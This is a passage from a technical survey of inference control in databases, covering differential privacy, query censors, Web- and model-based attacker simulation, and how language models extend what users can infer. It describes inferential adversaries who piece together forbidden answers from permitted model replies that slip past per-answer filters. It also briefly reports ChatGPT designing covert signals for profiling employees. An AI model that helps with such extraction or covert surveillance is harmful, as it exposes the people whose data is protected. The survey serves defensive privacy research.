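If no row is critical for both the secret and the release, the two depend on separate sets of independent rows, so they are independent. To prove the converse, take a yes-or-no secret S and a yes-or-no release V, and let *x* be the probability that a particular row is present. The row is either present or absent, so the formula for P[S and V] can contain *x* but not *x*². If the row is critical for both S and V, then P[S] and P[V] each contain *x*, and their product contains *x*². P[S and V] therefore can't equal P[S] × P[V] for all row probabilities,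 so under some of them the release reveals something about the secret.

This solves part of the problem of outside knowledge, since the guarantee holds whatever users believe about how likely each row is. For queries in which extra rows never remove an answer, security under one set of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 guarantees security under all other such sets. If each of several releases is secure alone, users who collude by pooling them still learn nothing about the secret.

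For queries that join simple conditions with "and", the test is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The difficulty grows with the length of the queries, not with the amount of data. A quick version of the test compares each condition in the secret with each condition in the release and reports a problem if one row could satisfy both. It can raise false alarms, though Miklau and Suciu consider these rare.

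The standard rules out many releases. If a company wants to publish names with ranks and keep names with salaries secret, every possible row is critical for both, so it can't publish the ranks, even without a pay rule. The standard does allow the company to publish the list of names in Management when the secret is the list of names in Human Resources, because the two lists use different rows.

But that result depends on the rows being independent, and real rows rarely are. If users know that each employee works in only one department, they can infer from finding Ames in Management that Ames is not in Human Resources. To cover this, Miklau and Suciu extended the definition to include prior knowledge K, comparing the user's probabilities before and after publication, with K assumed true in both cases. When K consists of keys, the test must also reject any release with a critical row that shares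 a key with a critical row of the secret, so the two department lists fail.

Knowing how many rows the table has, or just an upper or lower limit, weakens security more. Miklau and Suciu proved that no secret is then secure against any release, apart from trivial ones whose answer is fixed in advance. In a table with exactly 200 rows, the presence of one row makes every other row slightly less likely. Most people could give some limit for the number of patients in a hospital, so few real systems could meet the standard.

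(Telling users more can occasionally help. If the only row critical for both the secret and the release is one that links Ames to extension 1, the company can announce whether that row exists. The later release then adds nothing, although the announcement itself may have revealed something.)

Miklau and Suciu left arbitrary relationships between rows as an open problem. Their method can give a guarantee relative to knowledge that someone has written down as K. It gives no guarantee against a user who has heard that if Ames has extension 1, then Bello earns 62,000.

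They also proposed weaker standards. Under one, the owner accepts a release if the largest proportional rise in the probability of any positive statement about the secret is small. Under the other, which they developed with Nilesh Dalvi, the owner accepts a release if the chance of guessing the secret approaches zero as the number of possible values grows and the table's expected size stays the same. These standards allow the tiny leak from a list of names. The owner must still judge cases such as two published lists, one of names with departments and one of departments with phone numbers. If each department has four people, anyone with both lists has a 25 percent chance of guessing a person's number.

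### Differential privacy

Under differential privacy, Dwork and McSherry's replacement for Dalenius's goal, the system adds randomness to its answers. Write f for the randomized system, and let D₁ and D₂ be neighbours, which usually means two databases that differ in one record. For every set O of possible outputs, the system must satisfy

$$\Pr[f(D_1) \in O] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[f(D_2) \in O]$$

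The owner chooses ε. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so any output is at most about 10.5 percent more likely with Bello's record than without it, and vice versa.

Suppose 40 employees took medical leave, including Bello. Without Bello's record, the count would be 39. The system adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. One record can change a count by at most 1, so the scale of the noise must be 1/ε, which is 10 when ε is 0.1. A published figure of 47 is then almost as likely if the true count is 39 as if it is 40.

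The bound holds whatever the user already knows, because the inequality covers every set of outputs. For any user, the figures that would lead that user to conclude that Bello took leave form one of the sets O. Adding or removing Bello's record changes the probability that the system publishes one of these figures by at most a factor of 1.105. This limit applies whichever figures are in the set, so it can be guaranteed without knowing what the user knows.

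Even a user who knows every record but Bello's learns little about Bello from the answer. If the user thinks Bello is as likely as not to have taken leave, the answer can raise that probability to at most 52.5 percent. If the user was already 90 percent sure, the answer can raise that to at most about 90.9 percent. Outside knowledge affects the user's starting estimate, but it does not change the limit on how much the answer can shift the odds.

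The noise makes answers less accurate, especially for small groups. An average error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 40,000 but is a quarter of a count of 40. Totals of large amounts need more noise. If salaries can be as high as 200,000, a payroll total needs noise with an average size of 2 million at ε = 0.1. For a firm of 300 people with a payroll of 20 million, that is an error of 10%. The ε values also add up over repeated releases, so ten answers at ε = 0.1 allow a combined factor of e, or about 2.7.

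Differential privacy still permits the inference about Terry Gross's height. One record barely changes the average of a large population, so the system can publish that average quite accurately.

Differential privacy also fits poorly when the secret is a single fact about an organization, such as a company's plan to merge. The plan may show up in many records, including travel bookings, legal bills and calendars. If 50 employees each book a trip to the other company's city, the databases with and without the merger differ in 50 records. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee then allows the probability of a given answer to differ by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148, between the two databases. A count of trips with an average error of 10 would easily reveal the 50 extra trips.

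The company could instead treat "merger" and "no merger" as neighbours. To keep the factor at 1.105 for all 50 bookings together, it would have to add noise with an average size of 500, which would make the trip count useless to the travel department. It would also have to know every kind of record that the merger affects. And many LOW users of a military or company database need exact answers, such as a mechanic who works from a list of aircraft parts.

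### Differential privacy for data with inference rules

The choice of neighbours can fail even when the secret is a single fact about a person. Hayder, Boiret and colleagues (2026) point out in *Onto-DP* that this choice makes differential privacy depend on assumptions about outside knowledge, although its users often describe it as free of them. They study attackers who know all but one fact in a database, as well as rules for deriving further facts.

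One example is a hospital database that links patients to doctors and doctors to departments. Under one rule, a doctor's patients are also patients of the doctor's department. The hospital first adds every fact that follows from the rule and then publishes the number of patients in oncology.

To decide how much noise to add, the hospital calculates the query's sensitivity, the most its answer can differ between neighbouring databases. It treats two databases as neighbours if they differ in one link, and it considers only databases to which the rule has already been applied. Moving a doctor with two patients to another department changes three links, one for the doctor and one for each patient, so those databases are not neighbours. The only possible single-link changes are reassigning a patient to another doctor in the same department and moving a doctor who has no patients. Neither affects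 the oncology count, so the hospital calculates a sensitivity of 0 and publishes the exact figure.

An attacker who knows everything except where this doctor works can learn the doctor's department with certainty from the exact count, because the count is two higher if the doctor works in oncology. Yet the release formally satisfies differential privacy for every positive ε.

Hayder and colleagues remedy this by comparing databases before applying the rules, so that two databases are neighbours if they can be derived from versions that differ in one link. They prove that the databases this kind of attacker considers possible are then exactly those the noise has to hide. The sensitivity in the example becomes at least 2, so the noise must be at least twice as large as for an ordinary count.

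The remedy could greatly increase sensitivity, because one missing fact may imply hundreds of others. Hayder and colleagues have not yet measured this effect, but they warn of possible "prohibitive sensitivity blow-ups". The hospital must also write down the rules its attackers know. Omitting a rule, such as one that links a drug to a department, could cause the same error again.

### Limits on what a language model's answers reveal

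A language model has no table of records to compare, so a guarantee for its answers needs a different starting point. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) starts with the person asking, an "inferential adversary" who wants the answer to a forbidden question and tries to work it out from permitted answers. This adversary doesn't need the model to produce forbidden text, so a filter that checks each answer separately may find nothing wrong.

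Let *q* be the forbidden question, A<sub>q</sub> the set of answers that the adversary must not learn, and *h* the record of the adversary's questions and the model's replies. Write *p*(*a* | *q*) for the adversary's belief in an answer *a* beforehand, and *p*(*a* | *h*, *q*) for the belief afterwards. The leakage is

$$\sum_{a \in A_q} p(a \mid h, q)\, \log \frac{p(a \mid h, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

Suppose there is one forbidden answer, and the adversary's belief in it rises from 0.1 to 0.9. With natural logarithms, the leakage is about 1.98. If the belief instead rises from 0.001 to 0.009, it also grows ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the adversary still thinks the answer is almost certainly wrong.

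The formula ignores beliefs in permitted answers, so an adversary who becomes certain of something false and harmless adds nothing to the total. This works better for protecting a dangerous recipe than for protecting a yes-or-no secret, where ruling out one answer reveals the other. A company that wants to hide whether it plans a merger would have to list both "yes" and "no" as forbidden.

Glukhov and colleagues then define a mechanism that stands between the model and the user. It must keep the expected leakage over its possible replies below a limit chosen by the owner. The limit must hold for every set of *k* questions and for every adversary whose prior beliefs belong to a given collection. The paper also calls this limit ε, though here it measures information rather than a ratio of probabilities.

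Their example of such a mechanism answers each question with probability *t* and otherwise returns a blank. A blank reveals nothing, so expected leakage falls in proportion to *t*:

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{largest expected leakage from one uncensored answer}},\ 1\right)$$

If that largest leakage is 0.5 and the owner accepts 0.05, the mechanism answers one question in ten.

An adversary who asks the same question ten times has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one real answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the expected leakage from *k* questions in separate conversations is at most *k*ε plus a term for how the replies depend on one another. That term disappears if, for example, the model's replies are deterministic. Without it, ten questions in the example could leak up to 0.5. To keep the total at 0.05, the owner would have to answer only one question in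 a hundred.

For ordinary users, if blanks are worthless to them, the mechanism also reduces the expected usefulness of each reply it covers to the same fraction *t*. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any mechanism that meets their definition, a user with an innocent question can learn much more than ε only if knowing the forbidden answer would leave that question largely unanswered, or if the replies make adversaries more confident in permitted conclusions. A chemistry student whose question overlaps closely with a forbidden one will therefore get little help.

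The bound is also an average. When the mechanism does answer, the user gets the whole reply, so expected leakage can be low even if complete disclosures occasionally occur. Calculating the bound requires finding the largest leakage over all possible questions. Glukhov and colleagues note that the number of combinations makes this increasingly hard as *k* grows, so they build their bound from single questions.

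But the guarantee depends most on the collection of prior beliefs. An adversary whose beliefs are not in the collection may learn far more than ε. If the owner tries to include everyone's beliefs, the collection will cover people who can infer a secret from an otherwise harmless reply, like the user who connected Bello's salary with the canteen's opening time. The largest leakage will then be high for almost any informative reply, and the mechanism will return mostly blanks.

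### Comparing the four on one query

| | What it protects | What it assumes | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | HIGH values that follow with certainty from LOW properties | Users reason from true rules that apply to every row alike | LOW data in every rule the search finds, including coincidences and keys |
| Miklau and Suciu | The secret, against any change in its probability | Rows are independent, apart from relationships written into K | Nearly everything that draws on the same rows as the secret |
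| Differential privacy | What one record adds to the output | The owner has chosen the right neighbours | Exact answers, and useful figures about small groups |
| Glukhov and colleagues | Forbidden answers, against a large expected rise in belief | The adversary's prior beliefs belong to the chosen collection | A share of all replies, including those to ordinary users |

Marks's criterion would hide Bello's rank from everyone, because rank 4 implies pay of 62,000. Miklau and Suciu's test would also hide it, and would do so even if pay at rank 4 varied. Both treat Ames and Diaz the same, although only Ames can use the rank.

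Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, the system could give only a nearly random answer about one person's rank. But a company with 3,000 employees at rank 4 could publish their average salary with a typical error of about 670. Anyone who already knew Bello's rank could then estimate Bello's pay well.

Glukhov and colleagues' mechanism could answer every time if the collection contained only people like Diaz, because learning the rank would not change their beliefs about Bello's salary. If the collection included Ames, the mechanism would have to return mostly blanks. Before choosing a setting, the owner would need to estimate how many of the people asking have seen a rank 4 payslip.

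## Ways of estimating what users know

An owner who can't list everything users know may still be able to estimate it well enough to check a release. Since the late 1980s, researchers have based such estimates on interviews with security officers, logs of earlier answers, search engines and, most recently, language models.

### Models built by hand

Ford Aerospace designed its Database Inference Controller around interviews with its user, a security officer. As Ashby and colleagues describe it, the tool would choose the questions, check the replies for consistency and completeness, then calculate how likely each inference was and recommend changes in classification. A "probabilistic inference network" linked each classified item to the groups of less sensitive items that could reveal it.

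Suppose the officer estimates that 30 percent of LOW users know what people at rank 4 earn, and that 95 percent of those users would work out Bello's salary from Bello's rank. The chance that a randomly chosen user can make the inference is then 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.29. If the owner's limit is 0.1, the tool recommends hiding ranks. But the result depends on the officer's estimate of 30 percent, which the tool can't check against anything outside its own model. The project ended with a top-level design, and Ashby and colleagues report no trials.

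SRI's prototype tool, DISSECT, needed less from the officer. Its main input was the database's schema, including the foreign keys, which are columns whose values point to rows in another table. DISSECT looked for pairs of tables connected by both a HIGH link and a chain of LOW links. For example, the link between employees and projects might be HIGH, while LOW columns give each employee's office and the project each office serves. The LOW columns reveal who works on what if only project staff work in those offices, but they reveal much less if half the people there are accountants for the whole company. DISSECT could not distinguish these cases, so the officer had to decide whether the two paths meant the same thing. DISSECT could then choose which columns to upgrade, using weights the officer had assigned.

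DISSECT also connected columns that the officer had declared to be of the same or overlapping types. If the employee and salary tables both had a start date column, it would detect that users could match the two columns. In SRI's example of start dates, however, coworkers remembered the dates, so there was no second column for DISSECT to connect. The prototype detected and removed the kinds of channel it was built for, but it used only limited outside information.

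AERIE, the Alabama project that started from named secrets, had a similar tool called Merlin. It searched a schema for a second path between two columns by following functional dependencies. It could also use subtype relationships, such as the fact that every manager is an employee. Merlin found second paths, but its developers recognized that it missed legitimate inferences and planned to move beyond functional dependencies. A schema search could not detect that a user might infer the secret construction site from a backhoe order, because the order is a stored value and not part of the schema.

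In an earlier project with a more encouraging result, researchers at the company TRW found that a tool could discover a classified relationship from basic facts about a field, even if nobody had stated the specific rule that led to it. This makes the officer's job easier, but someone still has to supply the basic facts.

The Alabama group built a program called Genie to test such tools. Genie simulates activities in a small artificial world and records them in a database, and the records contain realistic inferences for a tool to find. But Genie can only generate inferences that follow from its developers' rules, so a good score would not show how a tool handles knowledge the developers never considered.

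John Hale and Sujeet Shenoi's catalytic inference analysis (1997) allowed outside knowledge to be approximate. The analyst adds "catalytic" tables of outside knowledge, and the method works out what can be inferred from them and the database together. For instance, a pay survey might show that engineers with ten years' experience earn between 55,000 and 70,000. If the database shows Bello's job and start year, the analysis can derive a range for Bello's salary. Marks's search for exact rules could miss this inference. But the analyst must still think to add the pay survey, just as MITRE's controller depended on someone entering the right rules.

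### A censor that keeps a log

Controlled query evaluation puts a program called a censor between the user and the database. The censor keeps a log of what it assumes the user knows and updates the log after each answer. In one version, the censor lies when the truth would reveal a secret. In another, it refuses to answer. Biskup, Hartmann and colleagues, in *Efficient Inference Control for Open Relational Queries*, give this rule for yes-or-no questions when the censor may refuse and the user knows which facts the owner wants to protect:

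1. If the answer already follows from the log, give it.
2. If not, check whether the log and the true answer together imply a secret. Then check the log with the opposite answer.
3. If either check finds a secret, refuse. Otherwise, answer truthfully and add the answer to the log.

Suppose Ames's log contains the fact that everyone at rank 4 earns 62,000, and the secret is that Bello earns 62,000. Ames asks three questions, and the true answer to each is yes:

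- **"Does Bello work nights?"** Neither answer leads to the salary, so the censor says yes and records it.
- **"Is every night worker at rank 4?"** Combined with the log, a yes would put Bello at rank 4, so the censor refuses.
- **"Is Bello at rank 4?"** A yes would reveal the salary, so the censor refuses again.

If Ames had asked the second question first, the censor would have answered it and then refused to say whether Bello works nights.

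The check on the opposite answer keeps refusals from revealing secrets. Without this check, the censor would refuse the third question if Bello were at rank 4 and answer "no" otherwise. Ames could then infer from a refusal that Bello is at rank 4.

If the log is right, the censor protects the secret exactly, but it can't determine what the log should contain at the start. If the owner left the pay at rank 4 out of Ames's log, Ames would get all three answers and learn Bello's salary. Biskup and colleagues start the log with the database's own constraints, which might include the pay rule but would not include Ames's payslip.

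The method also requires a lot of computation. The log keeps growing, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether it implies a secret. Biskup and colleagues therefore restrict the allowed queries, secrets and table designs so that the censor can compare each query with the secrets by simple pattern matching, without a log.

This shortcut causes a problem when users ask for a list. Suppose a bank has two accounts, 123 for Smith and 456 for Jones, and must hide the fact that Smith is a customer. A user asks for all accounts and their holders and gets only "456, Jones". The user then asks whether account 123 exists, and the censor answers yes. A user who knows that the bank is hiding only Smith's account can conclude that 123 is Smith's. Biskup and colleagues prove that hiding the list of secrets from users prevents such inferences. But this requires the bank to be right about what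 users know, and a clerk may already have told someone that Smith's account is confidential.

### Two no-go theorems for censors

Even with a perfect log, a censor can't have every property an owner might want. One no-go theorem concerns censors that may refuse to answer but never lie. It says that such a censor can have at most two of these properties:

- It is effective, meaning that its answers never imply a secret.
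- It is minimally invasive, meaning that it withholds an answer only if the true answer would reveal a secret.
- It is repudiating, meaning that its replies are always consistent with some database in which no secret is true.

Suppose a user asks whether a secret is true. If it is, an effective censor must refuse to answer. If it isn't, the true answer is harmless, so a minimally invasive censor must give it. The censor then refuses only when the secret is true, so the owner can't plausibly deny it after a refusal. Biskup and colleagues' rule avoids this by refusing in both cases, but it also withholds some harmless answers.

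The other theorem concerns censors that never refuse and therefore sometimes have to lie. It assumes that users believe every answer, and it says that such a censor can't be both effective and minimally invasive. Suppose a company will close its sites in Leeds and York, and each closure is secret. A user asks three questions:

1. Is it true that if the canteen opens at eight, Leeds will close?
2. Is it true that if the canteen doesn't open at eight, York will close?
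3. Does the canteen open at eight?

The true answers to the first two questions are yes, because both sites will close anyway. Neither answer reveals which site will close, so a minimally invasive censor must give both. The censor then has no safe answer to the third question, because "yes" reveals that Leeds will close and "no" reveals that York will.

The censor can avoid this by also treating "at least one of these sites will close" as a secret and lying in reply to the second question. This fails when users already know that one of the secrets is true. For example, a hospital may want to hide each patient's diagnosis, but everyone knows that each patient has one.

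### Counting pieces of knowledge

A defender could also assume a limit on how much users know without specifying what they know. *Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (Martin, Kifer and colleagues, 2007) assumes that an attacker has at most *k* pieces of background knowledge. Each piece is an if–then statement, and combinations of these statements can express any knowledge about the data. Given a planned release and a value of *k*, a polynomial-time algorithm calculates the most that the release could disclose to such an attacker. The paper also gives an efficient way to change the data until this maximum is below a chosen limit.

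Suppose Ames, Bello, Cruz and Egan each took leave for a different reason: surgery, stress, flu or jury duty. The company publishes the four names and the four reasons without matching them. An attacker with no outside knowledge (*k* = 0) has a 1 in 4 chance of guessing that Bello's reason was stress. One piece of knowledge could rule out jury duty for Bello and raise the chance to 1 in 3. Two pieces could raise it to 1 in 2, and three could make the guess certain.

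(The if–then form of the first piece is "if Bello was on jury duty, then Bello was off with stress". Since nobody has two reasons, it can be true only if Bello was not on jury duty.)

By this count, someone who has seen Bello's doctor's note has three pieces of knowledge, because the note rules out the three other reasons. An odd rumor may count as only one piece and still reveal a lot. Suppose the company also publishes a second group of ten people, nine of whom had colds. Faro is in this group, and a user has heard that if Faro had a cold, then Bello was off with stress.

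The rumor rules out every case where Faro had a cold and Bello had some other reason. These cases had a probability of 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. That leaves 0.325, of which 0.25 belongs to cases where Bello had stress. The chance that Bello had stress is therefore 0.25/0.325, or about 77 percent.

The calculation covers such a rumor whether or not anyone has heard it, so the owner doesn't need to guess which facts users know. But the owner must choose *k*, with no obvious way to find out whether users have three pieces or thirty. A low value protects against too few users, and a high value can make the company withhold most of the detail. The algorithm also doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to know the worst pieces.

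Users may also know how common something is among different kinds of people. Suppose a warehouse worker and an office worker took leave, one for a back injury and one for flu. If warehouse workers are ten times as likely to injure their backs and both are equally likely to get flu, the chance that the warehouse worker had the back injury is 10/11, or about 91 percent. In *Anonymization with Worst-Case Distribution-Based Background Knowledge*, Wong, Fu and colleagues (2009) studied the worst case when attackers know such distributions, and believed they were the first to do so.

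### The Web as a stand-in for public knowledge

In 2007, Staddon and colleagues used the Web to find out what a reader could infer from a document. One example was a biography that the FBI had released after removing the subject's name. It still contained the words "Saudi", "magnate" and "half-brother", and a Google search for these words returned pages about the bin Laden family.

They write C for the documents someone plans to release, R for a reference collection such as the Web, and K for everything that can be derived from a collection. The inferences of interest are those that need both:

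$$\text{Diff}(C, R) = K(C \cup R) - (K(C) \cup K(R))$$

Nobody can calculate this set in full, so their algorithm approximates it with keywords:

1. Pick out the document's most distinctive words, meaning those that occur often in it but rarely in English generally.
2. Search the Web for small combinations of these words.
3. Pick out the most distinctive words on the top pages from each search.
4. If any of these words are on a list of sensitive terms, flag the combination for a person to review.

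They first tested whether the method could identify people. They took the Wikipedia biographies of 234 Californians and 106 people from Illinois, removed the names and extracted 20 keywords from each. They then searched for the top keyword, the top two, and so on, and checked whether the person's name appeared in the first three results outside Wikipedia. Ten or fewer keywords were enough to find almost all of the names.

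Some of the most useful keywords concerned other people. No result on the first page for "nfl francisco pro" mentioned O. J. Simpson, but the top three did once "nicole" and "goldman" were added. Simpson was tried for murdering his former wife Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman. The test was easier than identifying an anonymous blogger, because people with Wikipedia biographies tend to have many other pages about them. It also counted any mention of the name, and nobody checked whether the page was about that person.

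In a second test, the team looked for words that could reveal a sensitive condition in a medical record. They took 30 keywords from the Wikipedia page on each of two conditions, searched for all 435 pairs, and checked whether the top result mentioned the condition. For comparison, they did the same with general medical terms:

| Condition | Pairs from the condition's Wikipedia page | Pairs of general medical terms |
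|---|---|---|
| Sexually transmitted diseases | 70% | 25% |
| Alcoholism | 48% | 9% |

The search found that naltrexone and acamprosate, two drugs for alcoholism, could reveal that a patient had it. A clerk who didn't know the drugs might have left them in the record. But the method also flagged words such as "transmit" and "infected", which fit many other illnesses. The team reviewed the general terms that had led to sexually transmitted diseases and found no meaningful connections. Most of the results were lists of medical terms.

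Finally, they used the method to improve the FBI's redactions. After removing locations, citation titles and dates near September 11, 2001, they searched for combinations of two to five keywords and reviewed the results by hand. This led them to remove words such as "magnate" and the numbers of siblings the subject might have. But the algorithm missed a statement that the subject might be one of 20 children. It also recommended removing "Boston", which appeared only in the name of the *Boston Globe*, where a reader could guess it from "Globe".

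Speed limited the search. Each biography took about 20 minutes to process, even though the program looked at only three results per query, and Google allowed each registered developer 1,000 queries a day. Staddon and colleagues thought their shortcuts had almost certainly caused the program to miss inferences.

In *Detecting Privacy Leaks Using Corpus-based Association Rules*, Chow, Golle and Staddon refined the idea by measuring how strongly words are associated. A standard measure is the share of pages containing one set of words that also contain another. If 200 pages contain "sibling", "Saudi" and "magnate", and 160 of them also name Osama bin Laden, the strength of the inference is 0.8. A company can also apply the model to its private documents, which could add facts that employees know and the public does not, such as the pay scale. The model would still miss anything that nobody has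 written down.

Counting words that occur together is also a poor substitute for reasoning. Jones can work out Dalton's salary from the total and the two averages, but those figures may not appear on any page that gives the salary, so a tool has to do the subtraction to find the inference.

### A language model as a practice attacker

A language model can recall facts and combine them, so a data owner can use one to simulate an attacker. The model tries to infer the secret from a planned release, and the owner edits the release until the model fails.

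Robin Staab and colleagues automated this in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024). One model guesses personal details from a text, such as the author's age or home city, and explains which clues it used. Another rewrites the text to remove those clues, and the two steps repeat. They found that the edited texts revealed less than texts from commercial anonymization software and stayed more useful. But they used a language model to measure what the texts revealed, so the results don't show how well the edits protect against a coworker who knows the author.

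*Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) tested whether edits designed to defeat one attacker also work against others. Al Ameen used invented companies with public records such as news articles, filings and job advertisements. A program that runs on the owner's computer without a language model found the sentence that revealed each secret and planned the edits. Al Ameen then gave the edited records to four language models.

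The 188 secrets in this test each appeared in a single sentence. Before any edits, the four models each recovered between 114 and 158 of them. The planner then replaced specific statements with true but vaguer ones, such as changing "Board of directors" to "its senior governance". After this, three models recovered none of the secrets and the fourth recovered one, which it had missed before. Deleting the sentences worked about as well but changed far more text. Adding neutral, true sentences did not help.

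Al Ameen describes this result as expected in an easy case. Each secret had only one source, so editing that source was bound to hide it. Even so, a nearby unedited sentence let the models roughly work out one hidden fact about a company's hiring.

Real facts often have several sources. In a separate test on invented people, Al Ameen gave each person two records that stated how many children they had and which email provider they used. Deleting one record left every fact recoverable, so the defender had to find a set of deletions that removed every route to the fact. After those deletions, the program could no longer read the answers from the records, but guessing the most common answer was still right in 22 of 32 cases.

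Edits transferred much less well when the secret was a pattern in many records. In this test, two programs estimated when 16 people usually woke and went to sleep, based on their activity logs. One used the most common hour of first or last activity, and the other used the median. Al Ameen planned changes against the first program only:

| Change to the logs | Correct answers from the first program (of 32) | Correct answers from the second program (of 32) |
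|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 16 |
| Planned deletions, about 2.6 records per person | 13 | 15 |
| Planned decoys, about 14 records per person | 11 | 18 |

The decoys made the second program more accurate. To see how, suppose someone usually wakes at 7, and their first activity on seven days is at 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The most common hour is 7 and the median is 8. Decoy searches at 4 a.m. on three of those days could change the list to 4, 4, 4, 7, 7, 8 and 9. The most common hour would then be 4, but the median would be 7, the person's usual waking time.

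### What a failed attack shows

When a practice attacker fails, the owner can't tell from the failure alone whether the release no longer contains the secret or this particular attacker couldn't find it. A stronger model may succeed if traces of the secret remain, but it can only guess if none remain and the release was the only source.

Al Ameen gives some evidence of how much a judgment that a question is safe can depend on the choice of attacker. The programs and models tested at first never correctly answered 61 of 128 questions about the invented companies. Adding one more reader reduced this to 56, so five questions that had looked safe were answerable, at least for some companies.

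A correct answer can be misleading too, because an attacker may have guessed it. Al Ameen separates the two with this formula:

$$\text{Accuracy} = L \cdot RA + G$$

L is the share of answers that the record supports, RA is the share of those that the attacker reads correctly, and G is the share of all questions that the attacker gets right without support from the record. Suppose the record supports 20 percent of the answers, the attacker reads 70 percent of those correctly, and correct guesses add 26 points. The attacker's accuracy is then 40 percent, with 14 points coming from the record. An owner who keeps editing until the attacker is always wrong will remove harmless text without stopping the guesses.

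A more basic limit is that the model may not know the relevant private facts. If it has seen neither a rank 4 payslip nor the company's pay scale, the release of Bello's rank passes the test unedited, even though Ames can still use the rank to work out Bello's pay. The company could add Ames's payslip to the model's prompt and repeat the test, but only if it knew that the payslip mattered. A model can replace much of the list of public facts and common sense that an officer once had to write, but the officer still has to supply the private facts.

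An insider may also notice the edits. Al Ameen cites a retailer whose sequential order numbers let investors estimate its sales. The retailer began skipping numbers, but investors could detect this by placing orders at timed intervals. Anyone with an earlier copy of an edited record can compare the two versions and see what the owner wanted to hide.

### Deletion with an allowance for unknown rules

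*Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems when someone wants a fact deleted. In its example, deleting an employee's salary band from the table isn't enough, because the employee's team and job title still point to it. The employee's level also points to it, and their manager's name narrows down the level.

The system can delete some of these other entries too, but its choice of which to delete may reveal information. Suppose team and title predict salary only for band 3 and above. If the system deletes this employee's team and title, an observer can infer that the deleted band was probably 3 or higher. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore consider leakage from both the data that remain visible (V) and the pattern of deletions (P).

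These approaches limit how much V and P can change an observer's beliefs about the salary. They don't require the observer to be uncertain about it, since the observer may have learned it elsewhere. One possible target is what people could infer before the company stored the salary.

Any such limit depends on the rules that observers use to connect the remaining data with the deleted fact. Write Σ for the rules the defender has modelled and Σ* for all the rules that really hold. An "accounted" guarantee covers only inferences that use Σ. A "slack-aware" guarantee adds an allowance for the rules the defender has missed:

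$$\text{Leak}(V, P; \Sigma^*) \leq \text{Leak}(V, P; \Sigma) + \text{Slack}(V, P; \Sigma^* \setminus \Sigma)$$

The system enforces a limit on the first term on the right. The owner must either find a limit for the slack or report it as a remaining risk. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that a limit on the slack could come from assumptions about how many of the rules the model covers, or from statistical confidence in rules a program has found in the data.

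The slack can be large even if the missing rules reveal nothing by themselves. Suppose the company deletes the employee's level as well as the salary band, and the defender has modelled the rule linking managers to levels but not the rule linking levels to salary bands. An observer who knows only the modelled rule can narrow down the level but not the band, and one who knows only the missing rule has no level to apply it to. An observer who knows both can narrow down the band. The slack therefore has to include every inference that combines missing rules with modelled ones, which makes it hard to estimate by studying the missing rules separately.

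Private facts such as Ames's payslip aren't in the data, so statistical confidence in rules found there doesn't cover them either. The owner has to assume a limit for these facts or report the risk without one. The formula at least keeps this risk separate from what the system has checked, whereas a controller that reports only "no channel found" hides it.

Chakraborty and colleagues add that a guarantee can stop holding after the deletion. New records may strengthen a previously weak rule, and an updated prediction model may recover the deleted value from data that were safe to keep before. They propose that systems monitor for such changes and repair the protection when it fails, but doing this efficiently is still an open problem.

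## What changes when a language model draws the inference

When a user consults a language model, what that user can infer depends on the model's knowledge as well as their own. A model's knowledge is much the same for everyone who uses it, whereas the argument that no controller can know what users know assumed that outside knowledge varies from person to person. Nobody can list a model's knowledge either, but a defender can question a model far more freely than they can question a workforce.

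### The model's knowledge as a third term

Write K<sub>u</sub> for what a particular user knows. With R again for the released data and Cn for everything that follows, the user's reach without a model is

$$\text{Cn}(R \cup K_u)$$

A model adds its own knowledge, K<sub>m</sub>:

$$\text{Cn}(R \cup K_u \cup K_m)$$

Some conclusions need all three terms. Suppose a model learned in training that a union's published agreement sets grade D pay at 62,000. Diaz has never read the agreement, but knows that the company's rank 4 is the union's grade D. The database now releases Bello's rank, which is 4. Neither Diaz nor the model can work out Bello's salary alone, but if Diaz tells the model that rank 4 is grade D, it can infer that Bello earns 62,000. A defender who gives the model only the release tests only Cn(R ∪ K<sub>m</sub>), which doesn't contain Bello's salary.

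*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) applies a similar idea to systems of several AI agents. It defines compositional privacy leakage as a case where each agent's output is innocuous and only the combination of outputs reveals the sensitive fact. It measures this leakage for adversaries with auxiliary knowledge.

The formula leaves out part of the change. Cn contains every consequence, including those that would take a person years to derive, so it describes a user with unlimited time and skill. Real users conclude much less. A model supplies premises, but it also carries out steps that the user would not have managed, which brings the user closer to the limit in the formula. (K<sub>m</sub> also contains false statements, so some of what follows from it is wrong.)

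### Broad knowledge that every user shares

AERIE's knowledge base listed the parts of a backhoe only because someone had entered them. In *GPTKB v1.5*, by contrast, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extracted 100 million statements from GPT-4.1 for $14,000. Each statement links a subject to an object, such as a bridge to the city it stands in.

A model can also explain what ordinary records may indicate. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes a request for a product that would secretly profile employees. ChatGPT's design used signs such as "declining calendar density" and less contact with other teams to estimate who was likely to resign. A manager who could always see colleagues' calendars might never have thought to read them that way.

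Because anyone can consult the same models, a defender has to assume a higher minimum for what every user might know. Suppose 2 percent of LOW users have read the union agreement and 95 percent of those readers could use it. By the Ford Aerospace tool's method, the risk is 0.02 × 0.95, or about 0.02, well below a limit of 0.1. If 60 percent of users consult a model that learned the agreement, the risk rises to 0.60 × 0.95, or 0.57. The risk rises in the same way for every other channel that an owner tolerated because few people knew some public fact.

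Models differ in what they know, so the data owner has to assume that users have the most knowledgeable one they can get. A later model may know more, and the owner can't take back what it has already released.

### Reasoning done on the user's behalf

Thuraisingham raised a similar concern about data mining in the early 2000s. Users had needed to be fairly sophisticated to deduce secrets from the answers to their queries, but data mining tools let even naive users do it. A language model reduces the skill required further, because it accepts ordinary documents and questions in plain language.

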